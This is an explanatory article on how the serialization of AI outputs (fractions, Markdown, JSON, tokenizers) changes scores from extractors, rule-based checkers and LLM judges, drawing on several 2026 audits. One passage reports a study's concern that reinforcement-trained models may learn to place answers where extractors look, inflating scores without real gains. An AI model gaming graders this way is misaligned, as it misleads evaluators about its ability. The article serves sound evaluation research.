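# How Serialization Choices Change the Automated Grading of AI Outputs

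## Where encoding enters automated grading

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models, and a model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. The GSM8K test set, for example, has 1,319 school-level math word problems, each with one number as the reference answer. People rarely grade the outputs by hand. Instead, a program compares them with the reference answers, or a second language model judges them. Either way, the grader receives a string of characters, and different strings can carry the same content. A model can write one half as `1/2`, `0.5` or `\frac{1}{2}`, a table in HTML or Markdown, and a code change as a whole file or as a patch that lists only the altered lines.

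A serialization, or encoding, is the particular string used to write a piece of content. The grading pipeline is every step from a model's raw output to the reported score. If any step treats two encodings of the same answer differently, the score can change even though the content doesn't. Reports rarely state the choices involved. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks, treating each score as the output of five nested stages, and found that an outsider cannot reproduce 44 of the 72 pipeline settings from the documentation alone. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as only beginning to emerge.

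### Three kinds of automated grader

The simplest graders are metrics that compare strings or structures. Exact match gives full credit when two strings are identical and none otherwise. Most working versions clean up the strings first. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) describes a grader for factual questions that takes the text after a prefix such as "Answer:", strips articles, quotation marks and trailing periods, and accepts any alias that the public database Wikidata lists for the right entity. Structural metrics compare parts instead of characters, such as the cells of two tables or the members of two lists. Set-F1, for example, equals 2 × |P ∩ R| / (|P| + |R|), where P is the set of items in the model's answer and R is the reference set. A model that names one of two correct items and adds a wrong one scores 0.5. The score still depends on a rule for when two items match, so a model that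 writes the code `M1032` as "Mitigation 1032" gets no credit for it unless an earlier step converts one form to the other.

A checker is a program that decides whether an extracted answer equals the reference answer. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) gives a typical design for mathematics. The program extracts the final answer, normalizes it and the reference, and accepts the answer if the two match. If they don't, it compares them as numbers with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. If that also fails, it converts both to symbolic form, subtracts one from the other and accepts the answer if the difference is zero, with a five-second limit on this step. For code, a checker runs the submitted program against tests, so the encoding must be one that the test machinery can execute.

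An LLM judge is a language model that evaluators prompt to grade another model's output. It can treat "one half" and `0.5` as the same number without a hand-written rule. But its verdict can depend on anything in the prompt, including layout, and can vary between identical calls.

These graders tend to err in different directions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automated verifiers, separates false negatives, where the grader rejects a correct answer, from false positives, where it accepts a wrong one. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a rule-based checker made 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while an LLM judge made 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. The pattern has exceptions, such as one trained verifier in the survey that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Brittle handling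 of format is a common cause of false negatives, so much of the evidence on encoding concerns correct answers that lose credit.

### One answer through the pipeline

Suppose a question asks for the probability that a fair coin lands heads, and the reference answer is `0.5`. The tested model writes a few lines of reasoning and ends with this line:

`**Answer:** $\dfrac{1}{2}$`

The double asterisks are Markdown for bold type. The dollar signs mark mathematics in the typesetting language LaTeX, and `\dfrac` produces a full-size fraction, while the more common `\frac` adjusts the size to the surrounding text. A human marker would accept the answer at a glance.

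The evaluation harness is the software that runs a benchmark and scores it. It is separate from the agent scaffold, which gives a model its tools. The harness can affect the score before grading starts, because it sets where the raw output ends. Berriche and colleagues found that RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, stopped every response at the first newline. Qwen3.6 writes its reasoning first, so its responses were cut off before the answer. Dropping the stop rule, allowing long enough responses and removing the reasoning before grading raised its score by 85.9 percentage points.

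Many models enclose their reasoning between two tags. The pipeline deletes everything from one tag to the other, and its designers choose which markers count. If the pipeline leaves the reasoning in, later steps search it too and may pick up a value that the model considered and dropped. A rule that needs both tags removes nothing when a length limit cuts the response off before the closing tag. A length limit can also leave no room for an answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with its reasoning mode on and a limit of 256 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The reasoning used all 256, the answers had an average length of zero, and accuracy was 8.4%. The model failed to finish, which is not an effect of encoding, but the two can look alike in the score because both can leave an invalid response, meaning an output (or a verdict)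 from which the pipeline can extract nothing it recognizes.

Next comes the extractor, the rule or model that picks the final answer out of the longer response. On the coin answer, plausible rules disagree:

- *Entropy Regularization* uses the last `\boxed{}` expression, a LaTeX convention for marking final answers, and otherwise a phrase such as "the final answer is". The line has neither, so the response is invalid.
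- A rule that takes the last run of digits returns `2`, the denominator, which is wrong.
- A rule that takes everything after "Answer:" returns the fraction with two stray asterisks in front of it.

Markdown asterisks are a known problem for answer extraction. Berriche and colleagues print a multiple-choice extractor with separate patterns for bold and plain "Answer:" labels, because the plain pattern matches only if the letter comes directly after the colon and any spaces, and a bold label puts asterisks in between.

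If the extractor passes on `$\dfrac{1}{2}$`, normalization then tries to remove differences that don't affect meaning. Full normalization, called canonicalization, converts all encodings of the same content to one agreed string, the canonical form. Real normalizers do this only partially. The code that Hazy Research, a Stanford group, publishes for simple expressions deletes the dollar signs and rewrites `\frac{1}{2}` as `1/2`, but the rewriting step needs the backslash directly before `frac`, so it leaves `\dfrac{1}{2}` unchanged. Even `1/2` is a different string from `0.5`. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) uses a rule that compares values only when both sides are plain numerals, so it treats `\dfrac{1}{2}` as equal to `\frac{1}{2}` but not to `0.5`. A grader in the documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, compares answers symbolically if the math-verify package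 is installed and otherwise compares strings after stripping whitespace, so the coin answer could pass on one computer and fail on another.

A pipeline with an LLM judge inserts the answer into a prompt, along with the reference and usually the question. Its designers choose how much of the response to insert and whether to keep the Markdown and LaTeX source. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) prints a judge prompt that contains only the final answer, already separated from the reasoning, and lists 1/2 and 0.5 as equivalent. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) has a similar equivalence rule but gives the judge the whole solution and leaves it to find the answer. The coin answer should pass under either prompt, but it would fail under the first if an earlier extractor had reduced it to `2`. The prompt of Berriche and colleagues lists cues for finding a final answer, including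 the label "Answer:" and a single bolded line. Converting Markdown to plain text before this step would remove the bolding.

The judge's reply is also a string, and the prompt specifies its format. Berriche and colleagues ask for JSON, a text format made of named fields, with the extracted answer first, then CORRECT or INCORRECT, then one sentence of justification. The order of the fields may matter because a language model writes from left to right, so a judge asked for the verdict first would give it before copying out the answer.

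The verdict parser is the code that turns the judge's reply into a label or a number. A parser that searches for the letters CORRECT would also find them inside INCORRECT and pass every answer. Gulati and Wunder found a similar problem when reading a judge's YES or NO from the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens. A rule that accepts any token beginning with "no" matched 765 entries in the vocabulary of the model Gemma 3, including " November". Switching to exact matching changed their quality measure, the chance that the judge ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, by at most 0.0011. Parsing was highly reliable in the cybersecurity audit, where fewer than 0.01% of the 486,620 judge replies needed a fallback parser.

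Averaging requires a decision about invalid responses, and that decision can affect the score more than all the earlier steps. On one task in the benchmark CTI-Bench, the model Gemma-4 produced two readable answers out of 1,000, and both were correct. Berriche and colleagues report that its score is 100.0% if the pipeline drops the invalid responses and 0.2% if it counts them as wrong. Gulati and Wunder left truncated responses out of their analysis; counting them as errors would have raised the error rate of Llama 3.1 8B on the MATH benchmark from 49.4% to 54.8%. If the extractor finds nothing in the coin answer, either the model loses the point or the question is left out of its score.

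### The question, the answer and the verdict

Automated grading involves three encodings, which discussions of "format sensitivity" often conflate. One is the encoding of the question as the tested model receives it. Changing it can change what the model writes. Verma placed the same five worked examples before 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and varied only their order. Qwen3-8B scored between 35.8% and 69.8%. *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026) reports the effect of changing the prompt's content as well as its form. Of 198 problems, the tested model solved 56 only when the prompt included answer options and five only when it did not. The study's answer parser changed partway through the run, but uniformly re-scoring all 804 stored outputs changed no labels, so the parser did not cause the gap.

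This section concerns how the model's answer is encoded when the grader receives it. The model has finished answering by then, so the encoding cannot change its ability. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes this approach as inverting the usual robustness test. Earlier work rewrote the question and tested the model, whereas here the experimenter rewrites the answer and tests the grader. The encoding of the judge's verdict is a separate matter, and it can affect both what the judge concludes and how the parser reads the verdict.

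Sometimes the format is part of the task, as when a user asks for valid JSON that a program must read. In that case, it is correct to mark a badly formed answer wrong. According to Berriche and colleagues, none of the eight cybersecurity benchmarks was meant to test formatting, so penalizing an answer for its format on those benchmarks is measurement error.

### How researchers isolate the effect

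Re-scoring means grading stored outputs again with a changed grader. Re-generation means changing something earlier, such as the prompt or the length limit, and collecting new outputs. Re-scoring isolates the grader's effect because the outputs are identical in both runs. Verma applied three extraction rules to one stored set of Qwen3-8B's answers to GSM8K. The scores were 54.59%, 87.87% and 90.37%, and none of that gap can come from the model. Re-scoring does not show which rule is right, since that requires human-labelled answers, and it covers only the encodings in the stored outputs. Re-generation can test changes that re-scoring cannot, but the new outputs may differ in content as well as form.

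Re-formatting experiments isolate the effect of encoding by giving the same grader one answer written in two ways. Xin applied 43 rewriting rules to reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. When a rule preserves meaning by construction, any rejection is an error, so no human has to judge it. Xin acknowledges that the resulting error rates do not convert into benchmark points, because real models do not produce the rewritten forms equally often.

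For an LLM judge, the usual measure is the flip rate, the share of items whose verdict changes between two conditions. It means little without the rerun noise, which is the flip rate when the evaluator repeats the same grading call. If 5% of verdicts flip after re-formatting and 4% flip on a plain repeat, the encoding explains little of the 5%.

Case reports from public leaderboards show that such errors occur in pipelines people rely on, but not how often, since users report only the errors they notice. Audits of whole benchmarks provide counts. Berriche and colleagues checked eight benchmarks for 15 types of failure each and found 34 instances among the 120 combinations. Twelve of the 34 were faults in the datasets, such as wrong reference answers, so the total is not a count of encoding errors, and it covers only one field. One can also work out by formal argument, without any outputs,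 what a grader would have to do for the encoding of an answer to make no difference.

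## Why the same content can get different scores

For an answer's score not to depend on its encoding, the grader must treat all strings with the same content alike. For a given test, let x ~ y mean that the outputs x and y have the same content for the purposes of that test. This should be an equivalence relation: every output is equivalent to itself, x ~ y implies y ~ x, and if x ~ y and y ~ z then x ~ z. It therefore divides all possible outputs into classes. On an arithmetic test, `1/2`, `0.5` and `\frac{1}{2}` would be in one class and `2` in another.

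Let g(x, r) be the score that a grader gives output x against reference answer r. The grader is invariant under ~ if g(x, r) = g(y, r) for every reference r whenever x ~ y. Exact match fails this condition if any class under ~ contains two different strings x and y, because with x as the reference, x scores 1 and y scores 0. Edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one string into another, fails too, because the distance from x to itself is zero and the distance from x to y is positive.

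Invariance alone does not make a grader useful, since a grader that passes every answer has it. A useful grader must also respond when the content changes. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, test both requirements on LLM judges that label an AI agent's actions safe or unsafe under a written policy. Verdicts should stay fixed when the policy changes only in wording, and should move in the expected direction when it becomes more lenient. The study rewrote the policy text in the judge's prompt and left the graded actions alone, but the same requirements apply when answers are rewritten. The judges did well on the second requirement but less well on the first. Switching from a strict to a lenient policy flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe.

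Converting outputs to a canonical form before scoring is a general way to make a grader invariant. Let c map each output to one agreed member of its class, so that c(x) = c(y) exactly when x ~ y. If the pipeline scores c(x) against c(r), any deterministic grader gives equivalent outputs the same score, because it receives the same string for each. Exact match then accepts an answer if and only if it is equivalent to the reference.

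A normalization function causes false negatives if it leaves some equivalent strings different, and false positives if it maps strings with different content to the same form. Most normalization code in use makes both kinds of mistake.

### Token F1 and key order

Token F1 is a common metric for short answers. It splits the output and the reference into tokens (here, words) and applies the set-F1 formula, counting repeated words as often as they occur. *SQuAD* (2016), which introduced a large set of questions about text passages, uses it alongside exact match and ignores punctuation and articles in both. If the reference is "state-of-the-art system" and a model writes "state of the art system", the score depends on how the scorer handles the hyphens.

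| Rule | Reference tokens | Output tokens | Shared | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split on spaces | state-of-the-art, system | state, of, the, art, system | 1 | 0.286 |
| Delete punctuation, then articles | stateoftheart, system | state, of, art, system | 1 | 0.333 |
| Replace punctuation with spaces, then delete articles | state, of, art, system | state, of, art, system | 4 | 1.0 |

In the top row, the model's five tokens include one of the two reference tokens, so F1 is 2 × 1 / (5 + 2). The middle row follows the SQuAD 2.0 evaluation script that Hugging Face hosts, and the bottom row follows the TriviaQA script that TensorFlow distributes. The normalizing function in both scripts has the same comment, "Lower text and remove punctuation, articles and extra whitespace", so readers of a paper that repeated this description could not tell which score to expect.

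Replacing punctuation with spaces is better here but not in general. It turns "U.S." into two tokens, "u" and "s", neither of which matches "US", while deleting punctuation makes "U.S." and "US" identical. But deletion also makes "1.5" identical to "15", so the SQuAD script would accept an answer that is wrong by a factor of ten. The script would also accept "vitamin" for "vitamin A", because it lowercases the text and then deletes the "a" as an article.

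JSON shows the same problem in structured data. The order of the field names (the keys) in a JSON object carries no meaning. Take this reference for a football fixture:

`{"home": "Oslo", "away": "Bergen"}`

One model writes the same fixture with the keys in the other order, `{"away": "Bergen", "home": "Oslo"}`. Another keeps the key order but wrongly swaps the teams, `{"home": "Bergen", "away": "Oslo"}`. Exact match rejects both. Token F1 on space-separated tokens scores the correct answer 0, since every token has a different bracket or comma attached, and the wrong answer 0.5. With the SQuAD normalization, both score 1.0, because token F1 ignores word order and the two outputs contain the same four words. A grader that parses the JSON and sorts the keys before comparing accepts the first and rejects the second.

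In *Beyond String Matching*, Horn and Keuper (2026) report the same pattern in tables that software extracted from PDF files. The Greek letter alpha may appear as the character itself, an HTML code or the LaTeX command `\alpha`, and a string comparison treats these as different. But a lost decimal point that turns 1.12 into 112 changes only one character, so it barely lowers the score. Tree-based table metrics have the same problem because they compare the text inside cells in a similar way.

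### BLEU and SacreBLEU

Machine translation researchers had this problem long before LLM judges existed. Their dominant metric, BLEU, introduced in 2002, compares a system's translation with a human one. For each length from one to four words, it computes the proportion of the system's n-grams (runs of consecutive words) that also occur in the human reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four proportions and multiplies it by a penalty if the translation is shorter than the reference. The tokenizer determines what counts as a word, so changing the tokenizer can change the counts and therefore the score.

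In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) took one system's translations for 12 language pairs and scored the same translations under several common ways of processing the text. For German to English, the score was 31.2 with a widely used external tokenizer and 33.0 with the tokenizer built into the official scoring script of WMT, the annual machine translation conference. The gap between the lowest and highest score averaged about 1 point, and Post notes that such gaps often exceed the gains that papers report for new methods.

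No fixed correction can repair the old scores, because the official tokenizer raised the German-to-English score but lowered the English-to-Russian score from 33.3 to 32.0. Readers also often couldn't tell which setting a paper had used. Post checked seven well-cited papers and marked four as unclear, including the one that introduced the transformer.

The largest distortions came from processing the reference. Some older systems replaced rare words with a placeholder, and a researcher could easily apply the same step to the reference by accident, so that placeholders in the output match those in the reference. In a simulation of this mistake, the English to Finnish score rose from 22.2 to 25.4. Post found a smaller effect in his own workflow, where preprocessing the reference had shifted scores by half a point.

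To fix this, he built SacreBLEU, a tool that takes untokenized translations and applies its own tokenizer to them and to the reference. It also downloads the standard references itself, so users never handle them. With the score, it prints a short string recording the test set, tokenizer, treatment of case, smoothing and software version. He pointed to a precedent in research on sentence parsing, where a shared program and settings file had kept scores comparable for almost thirty years.

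*TensorBLEU* (2025) still describes SacreBLEU as the standard for published scores. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) cites Post's finding but validates its own BLEU code against a different library, NLTK, to within 10⁻⁵. This agreement confirms the arithmetic, but it doesn't make the scores comparable with SacreBLEU's, because NLTK's function expects text that the caller has already split into words.

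A shared standard can also be wrong for a particular task. Sign language researchers often write signs as glosses, which are labels such as `HAMBURG1*`. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) prints one pair of gloss sequences that scores 25.61 with SacreBLEU's default tokenizer and 10.18 with tokenization switched off, the setting the paper recommends. The default splits off the asterisks as separate words, which then match each other, so researchers who all used it would get identical scores that still credited translations for shared punctuation. In code summarization, which also borrowed BLEU, *Code to Comment "Translation"* (2020) gives an example in which tokenization changes the score by more than 15 points under one variant of BLEU and by nearly 40 under another.

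### Why an LLM judge has no guarantee

An LLM judge converts its prompt to tokens with its own tokenizer, then uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for each possible next token, including the one that begins the verdict. The strings `0.5` and `\frac{1}{2}` represent the same number but become different tokens, so the judge can give them different probabilities of passing. Training may bring those probabilities close together, particularly for encodings that are common in the training data, but only measurement can show how close.

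Evaluators can tell the judge in the prompt to treat different formats as equivalent. Horn and Keuper instruct their judge that Markdown, HTML and plain text are all acceptable "as long as no information is lost". This should help, but the instruction is only more input to the model, and the judge can follow it on some items and not others.

A small change in probability alters the verdict only if it crosses the decision threshold. An answer whose chance of a pass falls from 0.97 to 0.90 still passes, while one that falls from 0.52 to 0.48 fails. This makes flips more likely on close calls, but Weng and colleagues found that 18% to 43% of flips fell on clear cases, even though three annotators had certified the rewrites as equivalent. They treat this as an upper bound because one rewrite moved a policy's exceptions to the front, which may have changed which rule stood out.

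In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had four judge models read 3,822 short responses about two people and decide which of the two, if either, each response singled out. They then used rules to alter the spelling, informality or punctuation of the responses and had the models judge them again. Removing about 30% of punctuation marks, and lowercasing some of the texts, flipped 0.7% of verdicts for the most robust judge and 4.3% for the least robust. Typos flipped up to 10.7%. The three judges that ran locally always chose their most probable token, so random sampling can't explain their flips. The fourth, GPT-5.4, is a hosted model, and the researchers didn't repeat calls to it, so some of its 1.7% flip rate for punctuation could be variation between identical runs. The researchers assumed, without checking each text, that the changes preserved meaning, which is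 a safer assumption for a missing comma than for a misspelled name.

### The excess flip rate

The excess flip rate corrects the raw flip rate for rerun noise:

excess flip rate = flip rate between encodings − rerun noise

Weng and colleagues estimate rerun noise item by item. They send the original prompt three times and compute the share of the three possible pairs of verdicts that disagree. They then assign the item 1 if the rewritten prompt flips the verdict and 0 if it doesn't, subtract the noise, and average the results over all items. Without this correction, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked like the least stable judge, because it flipped 7% to 9% of verdicts under each equivalent rewrite. But its rerun noise was 6.8%, and the remaining excess of 1.1% was not statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 had rerun noise of only 0.7% and a statistically significant excess of 3.6%.

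The result also depends on how invalid responses are counted. Gemini 3 Flash often returned malformed JSON on the rewritten prompts. Its excess was 7.6% when those cases were excluded and 26.6% when each counted as a flip.

Subtracting the rerun noise of just one encoding from the flip rate between two encodings gives an approximate measure of the encoding's effect. Suppose the judge passes an answer with probability p in Markdown and q in HTML, and that calls are independent. The flip rate is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) and the rerun noise in Markdown is 2p(1 − p), so the excess is (q − p)(1 − 2p). With p = 0.7 and q = 0.9, the excess is −0.08 even though HTML raises the chance of a pass by 20 points, because the judge is also more consistent on the HTML version. Subtracting the average rerun noise of the two encodings gives (p − q)², which is zero only when the encoding makes no difference. Weng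 and colleagues reran only the original prompt, so the excess of −0.8% that they found for a larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, could hide a small real effect.

If a judge grades 1,000 answers twice, once with their tables in Markdown and once in HTML, the average score can stay the same even if the excess flip rate is large.

| | Pass in HTML | Fail in HTML | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass in Markdown | 520 | 80 | 600 |
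| Fail in Markdown | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The pass rate is 60% with both encodings, but 160 verdicts flipped, a flip rate of 16%. If rerunning the grader on the same encoding flips 4% of verdicts, whichever encoding is used, the excess is 12 percentage points. The pass rate stayed the same because 80 verdicts flipped in each direction, and opposite flips cancel in the pass rate but add up in the flip rate. A stable pass rate is therefore weak evidence that the encoding doesn't affect verdicts. The flips matter to anyone who uses individual verdicts, for instance to pick failed answers for human review or to reward a model during training.

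Changes in verdict do not necessarily cancel out. In the experiment by Ryu and colleagues, changes from neutral to biased outnumbered the reverse by up to 120 to 1, so noisy text was judged more biased on average. When Weng and colleagues added irrelevant details such as version numbers to the safety policy, most of the resulting changes were from safe to unsafe.

### Limits of the canonical form

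For some kinds of content, including mathematical answers in general, no program can compute a canonical form. In 1968, Daniel Richardson studied expressions built from a variable x, the rational numbers, π and ln 2 using addition, subtraction, multiplication, composition, exponentials, sines and absolute values. He proved that no algorithm can decide for every such expression whether it equals zero for all x. If a program could compute a canonical form for these expressions, it could test whether one equals zero by converting it and `0` to canonical form and comparing the two strings.

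Checkers can still compare some kinds of answers exactly. Fractions have a canonical form in lowest terms, and polynomials with rational coefficients have one once a program expands them and sorts the terms by power. The numerical answers in GSM8K are also easy to compare. For harder expressions, checkers use incomplete methods, such as the symbolic comparison in *Entropy Regularization*, which has a five-second limit. If the comparison succeeds, the two expressions are equal, but if it runs out of time, the checker rejects the answer even though it may be correct.

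Numerical tolerance has a different flaw. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, a checker treats 0 and 0.0000008 as equal, and 0.0000008 and 0.0000016 as equal, but not 0 and 0.0000016. This relation isn't transitive, so no canonical form can reproduce it. Rounding to six decimal places does give a canonical form, but it separates some very close numbers on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

As with expressions, no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave identically on every input, so code benchmarks run tests instead.

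The other limit is that the relation ~ depends on the test. A fraction and its decimal are equivalent on most arithmetic tests, but not if the question asks for a fraction in lowest terms. Tables can lose content in conversion. Markdown can't merge cells, so a program writing a complex table in Markdown has to repeat values or flatten the headers. Horn and Keuper count the result as equivalent only if a reader with only the Markdown table could still match every value to its headers unambiguously.

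Whether a JSON syntax error should affect the score depends on what the user asked for. Suppose a model returns the correct fixture with a stray comma before the closing bracket, `{"home": "Oslo", "away": "Bergen",}`. Standard JSON doesn't allow that comma, so a strict parser will reject the whole object. If the test is whether the model knows which team is at home, the pipeline can reasonably remove the comma before grading. If the user asked for valid JSON, the comma is an error in the content, and removing it would give the model credit for something it failed to do. Key order and spacing don't matter in either case. If a benchmark doesn't specify which it tests, two careful graders can score this output differently without either making a mistake.

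## Scoring the same answers with different extractors and checkers

Re-scoring experiments grade the same answers again, changing only the extractor or the checker. Most use mathematics problems, because the answers are short and a program can often check whether two answers are equal.

### Changing the extractor

Verma scored one stored set of Qwen3-8B's GSM8K answers with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in each response gave 1,192 correct answers out of 1,319 (90.37%). Taking the number after `####`, the marker that GSM8K's own solutions put before the final answer, gave 1,159 (87.87%), because some responses had their final value elsewhere. A looser rule searched for phrases such as "answer is" or for a closing equals sign, and used the last number only if it found neither. It gave 720 (54.59%). The net loss of 472 answers relative to the last-number rule therefore came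 entirely from responses in which a pattern matched, sometimes in the middle of the working.

Verma does not recommend the last-number rule for general use. The rule would mark a correct response wrong if the response ended with a remark containing another number. The names of such rules are also a poor guide to the scores they produce. In another run with the same model, problems and 512-token limit, Verma reports a "strict" accuracy of 92.04%, which is higher than all three scores above.

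Extraction can also change which model scores highest. Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, present an evaluation library, AuditKIT, and use it to compare three models on 100 items from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to be classified as positive or negative. They score the responses both as written and after a pattern-matching rule has extracted the label.

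| Model | Response as written | After extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 93% |
| Llama 2 13B | 58% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 90% | 96% |

Qwen2.5 replaced Llama 3.1 in first place, and the gap between first and last place shrank from 35 points to 5. The differences that remained after extraction were not statistically significant, so the second ranking is not reliable either. Arora and colleagues state that the responses were the same in both conditions, although the run times they report come from two separate runs.

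Extraction errors do the most damage when they affect only one side of a comparison. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) compares a model that combines several candidate answers with a model that solves the problem afresh. Its original extractor took the first valid answer in a response. If the model mentioned a candidate's answer of 50, checked it and settled on 42, the extractor returned 50. A model that never saw any candidates could not trigger this error. The researchers had not kept the original responses, so they generated new ones and scored each with two rules. The second rule took the last `\boxed{}` answer, then an answer tag, then the last "final answer" phrase, then the last line, and recorded which of these it had used. This record helps because a response that hits the length limit can be scored on its last line, which may hold only unfinished working.

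*Same Answer, New Box* (2026) raises a similar concern about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model whenever a checker accepts its answer. A model trained this way may learn to put its answers where extractors look, which would raise its score without improving its ability. The study scores the same outputs with the extractors of several evaluation harnesses and with one fixed extractor that reads only explicitly stated answers. If the fixed extractor finds no answer, the item counts as wrong, because skipping hard items would inflate accuracy. The fixed extractor found an answer in 87% of outputs from models before RLVR and 88% after. The study considers a comparison interpretable only if the extractor finds an answer in at least half of each model's outputs and the two rates are within 20 percentage points of each other.

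Gupta and Joshi report that extraction alone can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points. Berriche and colleagues also found extraction faults in cybersecurity benchmarks.

### How a rule-based checker compares two answers

Hugging Face wrote Math-Verify, a widely used rule-based checker, and later used it to re-score the mathematics results on its public leaderboard. According to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, Math-Verify extracts the answer, converts it into an expression in SymPy (a Python library for algebra), and compares that expression with the reference.

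Suppose the reference is `\frac{1}{3}` and the response ends with `\boxed{\frac{12}{36}}`. The extraction step returns `\frac{12}{36}`. A parser then turns the LaTeX into a tree representing 12 divided by 36. SymPy reduces this to 1/3, subtracts the reference and gets zero, so the checker accepts the answer.

If the parser does not recognize a command or fails on a stray character, the checker has no tree to simplify and must reject the answer, fall back on comparing strings or stop with an error. Some checkers never parse answers. They strip spaces and a few LaTeX commands and compare what is left, so they reject 12/36 unless someone has written a rule for reducing fractions.

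### Four checkers on rewritten reference answers

Hugging Face's evaluation guidebook reports that a standard harness accepts only about 94% of its own reference answers, and attributes the failures to LaTeX parsing. Starting from this figure, Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers with 43 rules in 14 categories to find out which correct answers a checker rejects. About 3,000 of the answers came from GSM8K, MATH and a collection called Big-Math. Xin generated the other 2,000 because sets and intervals make up only 0.1% of the real ones.

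The rules fall into three classes. The first preserves the mathematical meaning by construction, for instance by writing `\dfrac` for `\frac` or adding a final period. Xin calls the results certified equivalents, and rejecting one is a false negative. The second class makes changes that are correct only under some conventions, such as adding a unit or a box, so Xin reports the results without counting them as errors. The third class changes the meaning, for instance by adding one to a number, and accepting such an answer is a false positive.

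Xin ran each comparison in its own process with a five-second limit and recorded crashes separately from rejections. Otherwise, a checker that crashed on every wrong answer would appear to have rejected them all. The table gives the results for certified equivalents.

| Checker | Method | Rewrites | Gave a verdict | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math normalizer | Cleans up and compares strings | 28,570 | 100% | 95.2% |
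| Three-step cascade | Exact string, then numbers within 0.01%, then SymPy | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting (default) | Parses LaTeX | 31,266 | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain setting | Parses plain expressions only | 22,953 | 100% | 53.8% |

The cascade accepted every equivalent answer for which it returned a verdict, so all of its shortfall came from inputs it could not process. The two Math-Verify settings always returned a verdict but wrongly rejected many answers. A single accuracy figure would not distinguish these problems, although the cascade needs better error handling and Math-Verify needs better matching.

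The table shows that each checker's figure covers only the categories it is meant to handle, so the range from 53.8% to 95.2% does not compare identical inputs, although Xin describes it that way. Without the generated answers, the range narrows to between 57.5% and 88.3%, which is still large, and the cascade moves slightly ahead of the DeepSeek-Math normalizer. The default Math-Verify setting accepts 84.1% in that comparison.

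The two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the 31,266 pairs. Xin's tables imply that a little under half of these disagreements came from LaTeX fractions and other categories that the plain setting isn't meant to cover. The settings still disagreed on about 36% of the remaining pairs, so a paper that names only the library leaves out much of what determines its scores.

Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures under the default setting and 74.1% under the plain one. Both settings accepted `\frac{1}{2}` and rejected the same string followed by a period or a line break. Xin concludes that the main weakness is string clean-up, which is easy to fix, rather than LaTeX grammar. However, these shares of failures depend on the mix of tests, because half of the rewrites concerned whitespace and punctuation. The default setting rejected 37.2% of those and a similar share of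 the rewritten sets (37.5%), but there were only 634 rewritten sets. How much whitespace matters on a real benchmark depends on how often models end an answer with a stray period.

The rewrites whose correctness depends on convention produced even wider differences. The table shows the share that each checker accepted.

| Answer written | Math-Verify, LaTeX | Math-Verify, plain | DeepSeek-Math normalizer |
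|---|---|---|---|
| In a box | 75.1% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| In scientific notation | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With a unit | 100.0% | 50.0% | 100.0% |
| After "The answer is" | 39.6% | 28.2% | 48.9% |
| With a percent sign (20 tests) | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A pipeline that passed boxed answers to a normalizer expecting bare ones, without extracting them first, would mark every answer wrong, even though the normalizer was working as designed.

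Of the four checkers in Xin's off-by-one test, only the cascade accepted any wrong answers. It accepts an answer a for a reference r if |a − r| ≤ 10⁻⁴ × |r|. If a is r + 1, the condition holds exactly when r is at least 10,000. The cascade rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers to smaller references and accepted all 206 to larger ones, so its 16.0% error rate is the share of references in the test that were at least 10,000. A tolerance of 0.01% is reasonable for a measured quantity but not for a counting problem, where 10,001 is wrong if the correct answer is 10,000.

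### Answers that models wrote themselves

Unlike Xin's rewrites, real outputs can show how often these errors occur in practice, but someone has to decide which answers are correct.

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compares models before and after they are trained to follow instructions. It grades their MATH-500 answers with a standard rule-based grader and with Math-Verify. The base version of Qwen3-14B led the instruction-tuned version by 10.8 points under the standard grader, but by only 0.8 under Math-Verify. For Kimi-K2, the tuned version led by 0.4 points under the standard grader, and the base version led by 0.4 under Math-Verify. Switching to Math-Verify raised the tuned Qwen3-14B from 78.0% to 84.4% but lowered the tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 from 95.2% to 89.4%, so Math-Verify is not simply more lenient. These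 scores count a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts passes. This hides many false negatives, because a solved problem is missed only if the checker rejects every correct attempt, but a single wrongly accepted attempt can inflate the score.

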